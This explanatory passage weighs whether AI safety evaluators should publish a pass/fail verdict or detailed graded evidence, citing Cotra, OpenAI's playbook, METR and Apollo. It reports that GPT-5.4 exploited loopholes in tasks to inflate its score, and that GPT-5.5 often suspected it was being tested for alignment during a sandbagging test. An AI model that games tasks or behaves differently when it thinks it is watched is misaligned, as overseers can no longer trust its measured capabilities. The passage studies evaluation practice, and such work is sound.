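This argument only works if people trust the evaluator. An Apollo researcher who has spent four months with training data and internal records will know far more than "verified" or "falsified" can convey. The verdict is therefore a binary report, only as believable as the researcher who gives it. Li and Xu's theorem adds no further support for the argument. Apollo's four verdicts also add up to a graded result, like any other set of pass/fail tests.

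### The case for graded evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra thinks people are talking about verifying claims before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. On this view, a pass mark would be premature because nobody knows where to set it.

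Cotra expects three benefits from openness. Developers would learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid development, could join the debate. The public could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reported only a verdict, it would be very hard to tell whether it had been rigorous or too friendly with the developer.

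OpenAI's playbook gives practical support for detailed reports, with examples where a bare result would have misled people. METR's first measurement of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If the cut-off for concern had been 10 hours, excluding them would have moved the model from above it to below it. An evaluator that wanted the model released would have a strong reason to look for loopholes behind a high score and no reason to check whether refusals had caused a low one. Readers can guard against this only if the report gives both estimates.

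Test results also depend on the budget, meaning how much text the model can process. When the UK institute raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A model that passes at the smaller budget might fail at the larger one. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports state the budget, tools, number of attempts and checks for known faults.

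In a third case, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by giving it questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to block its release. The model clearly passed, answering almost perfectly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. Readers told only that the model passed would not learn about these signs, which are the best reason to doubt the result.

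Neither Cotra nor the supporters of a verdict share Li and Xu's assumption that an evaluator will lie whenever lying benefits it. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators like METR "are not outright lying", but she does not want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement as well. If Li and Xu are right about a particular evaluator, its published numbers are no more reliable than its verdicts, except where someone can check them. If Cotra is right, a pass/fail format discards information without making the reporting more honest.

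Cotra also concedes that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she can. A reader could not interpret the November assessment of Anthropic as well as its evaluators could, because the public has the conclusion but not most of the best evidence.
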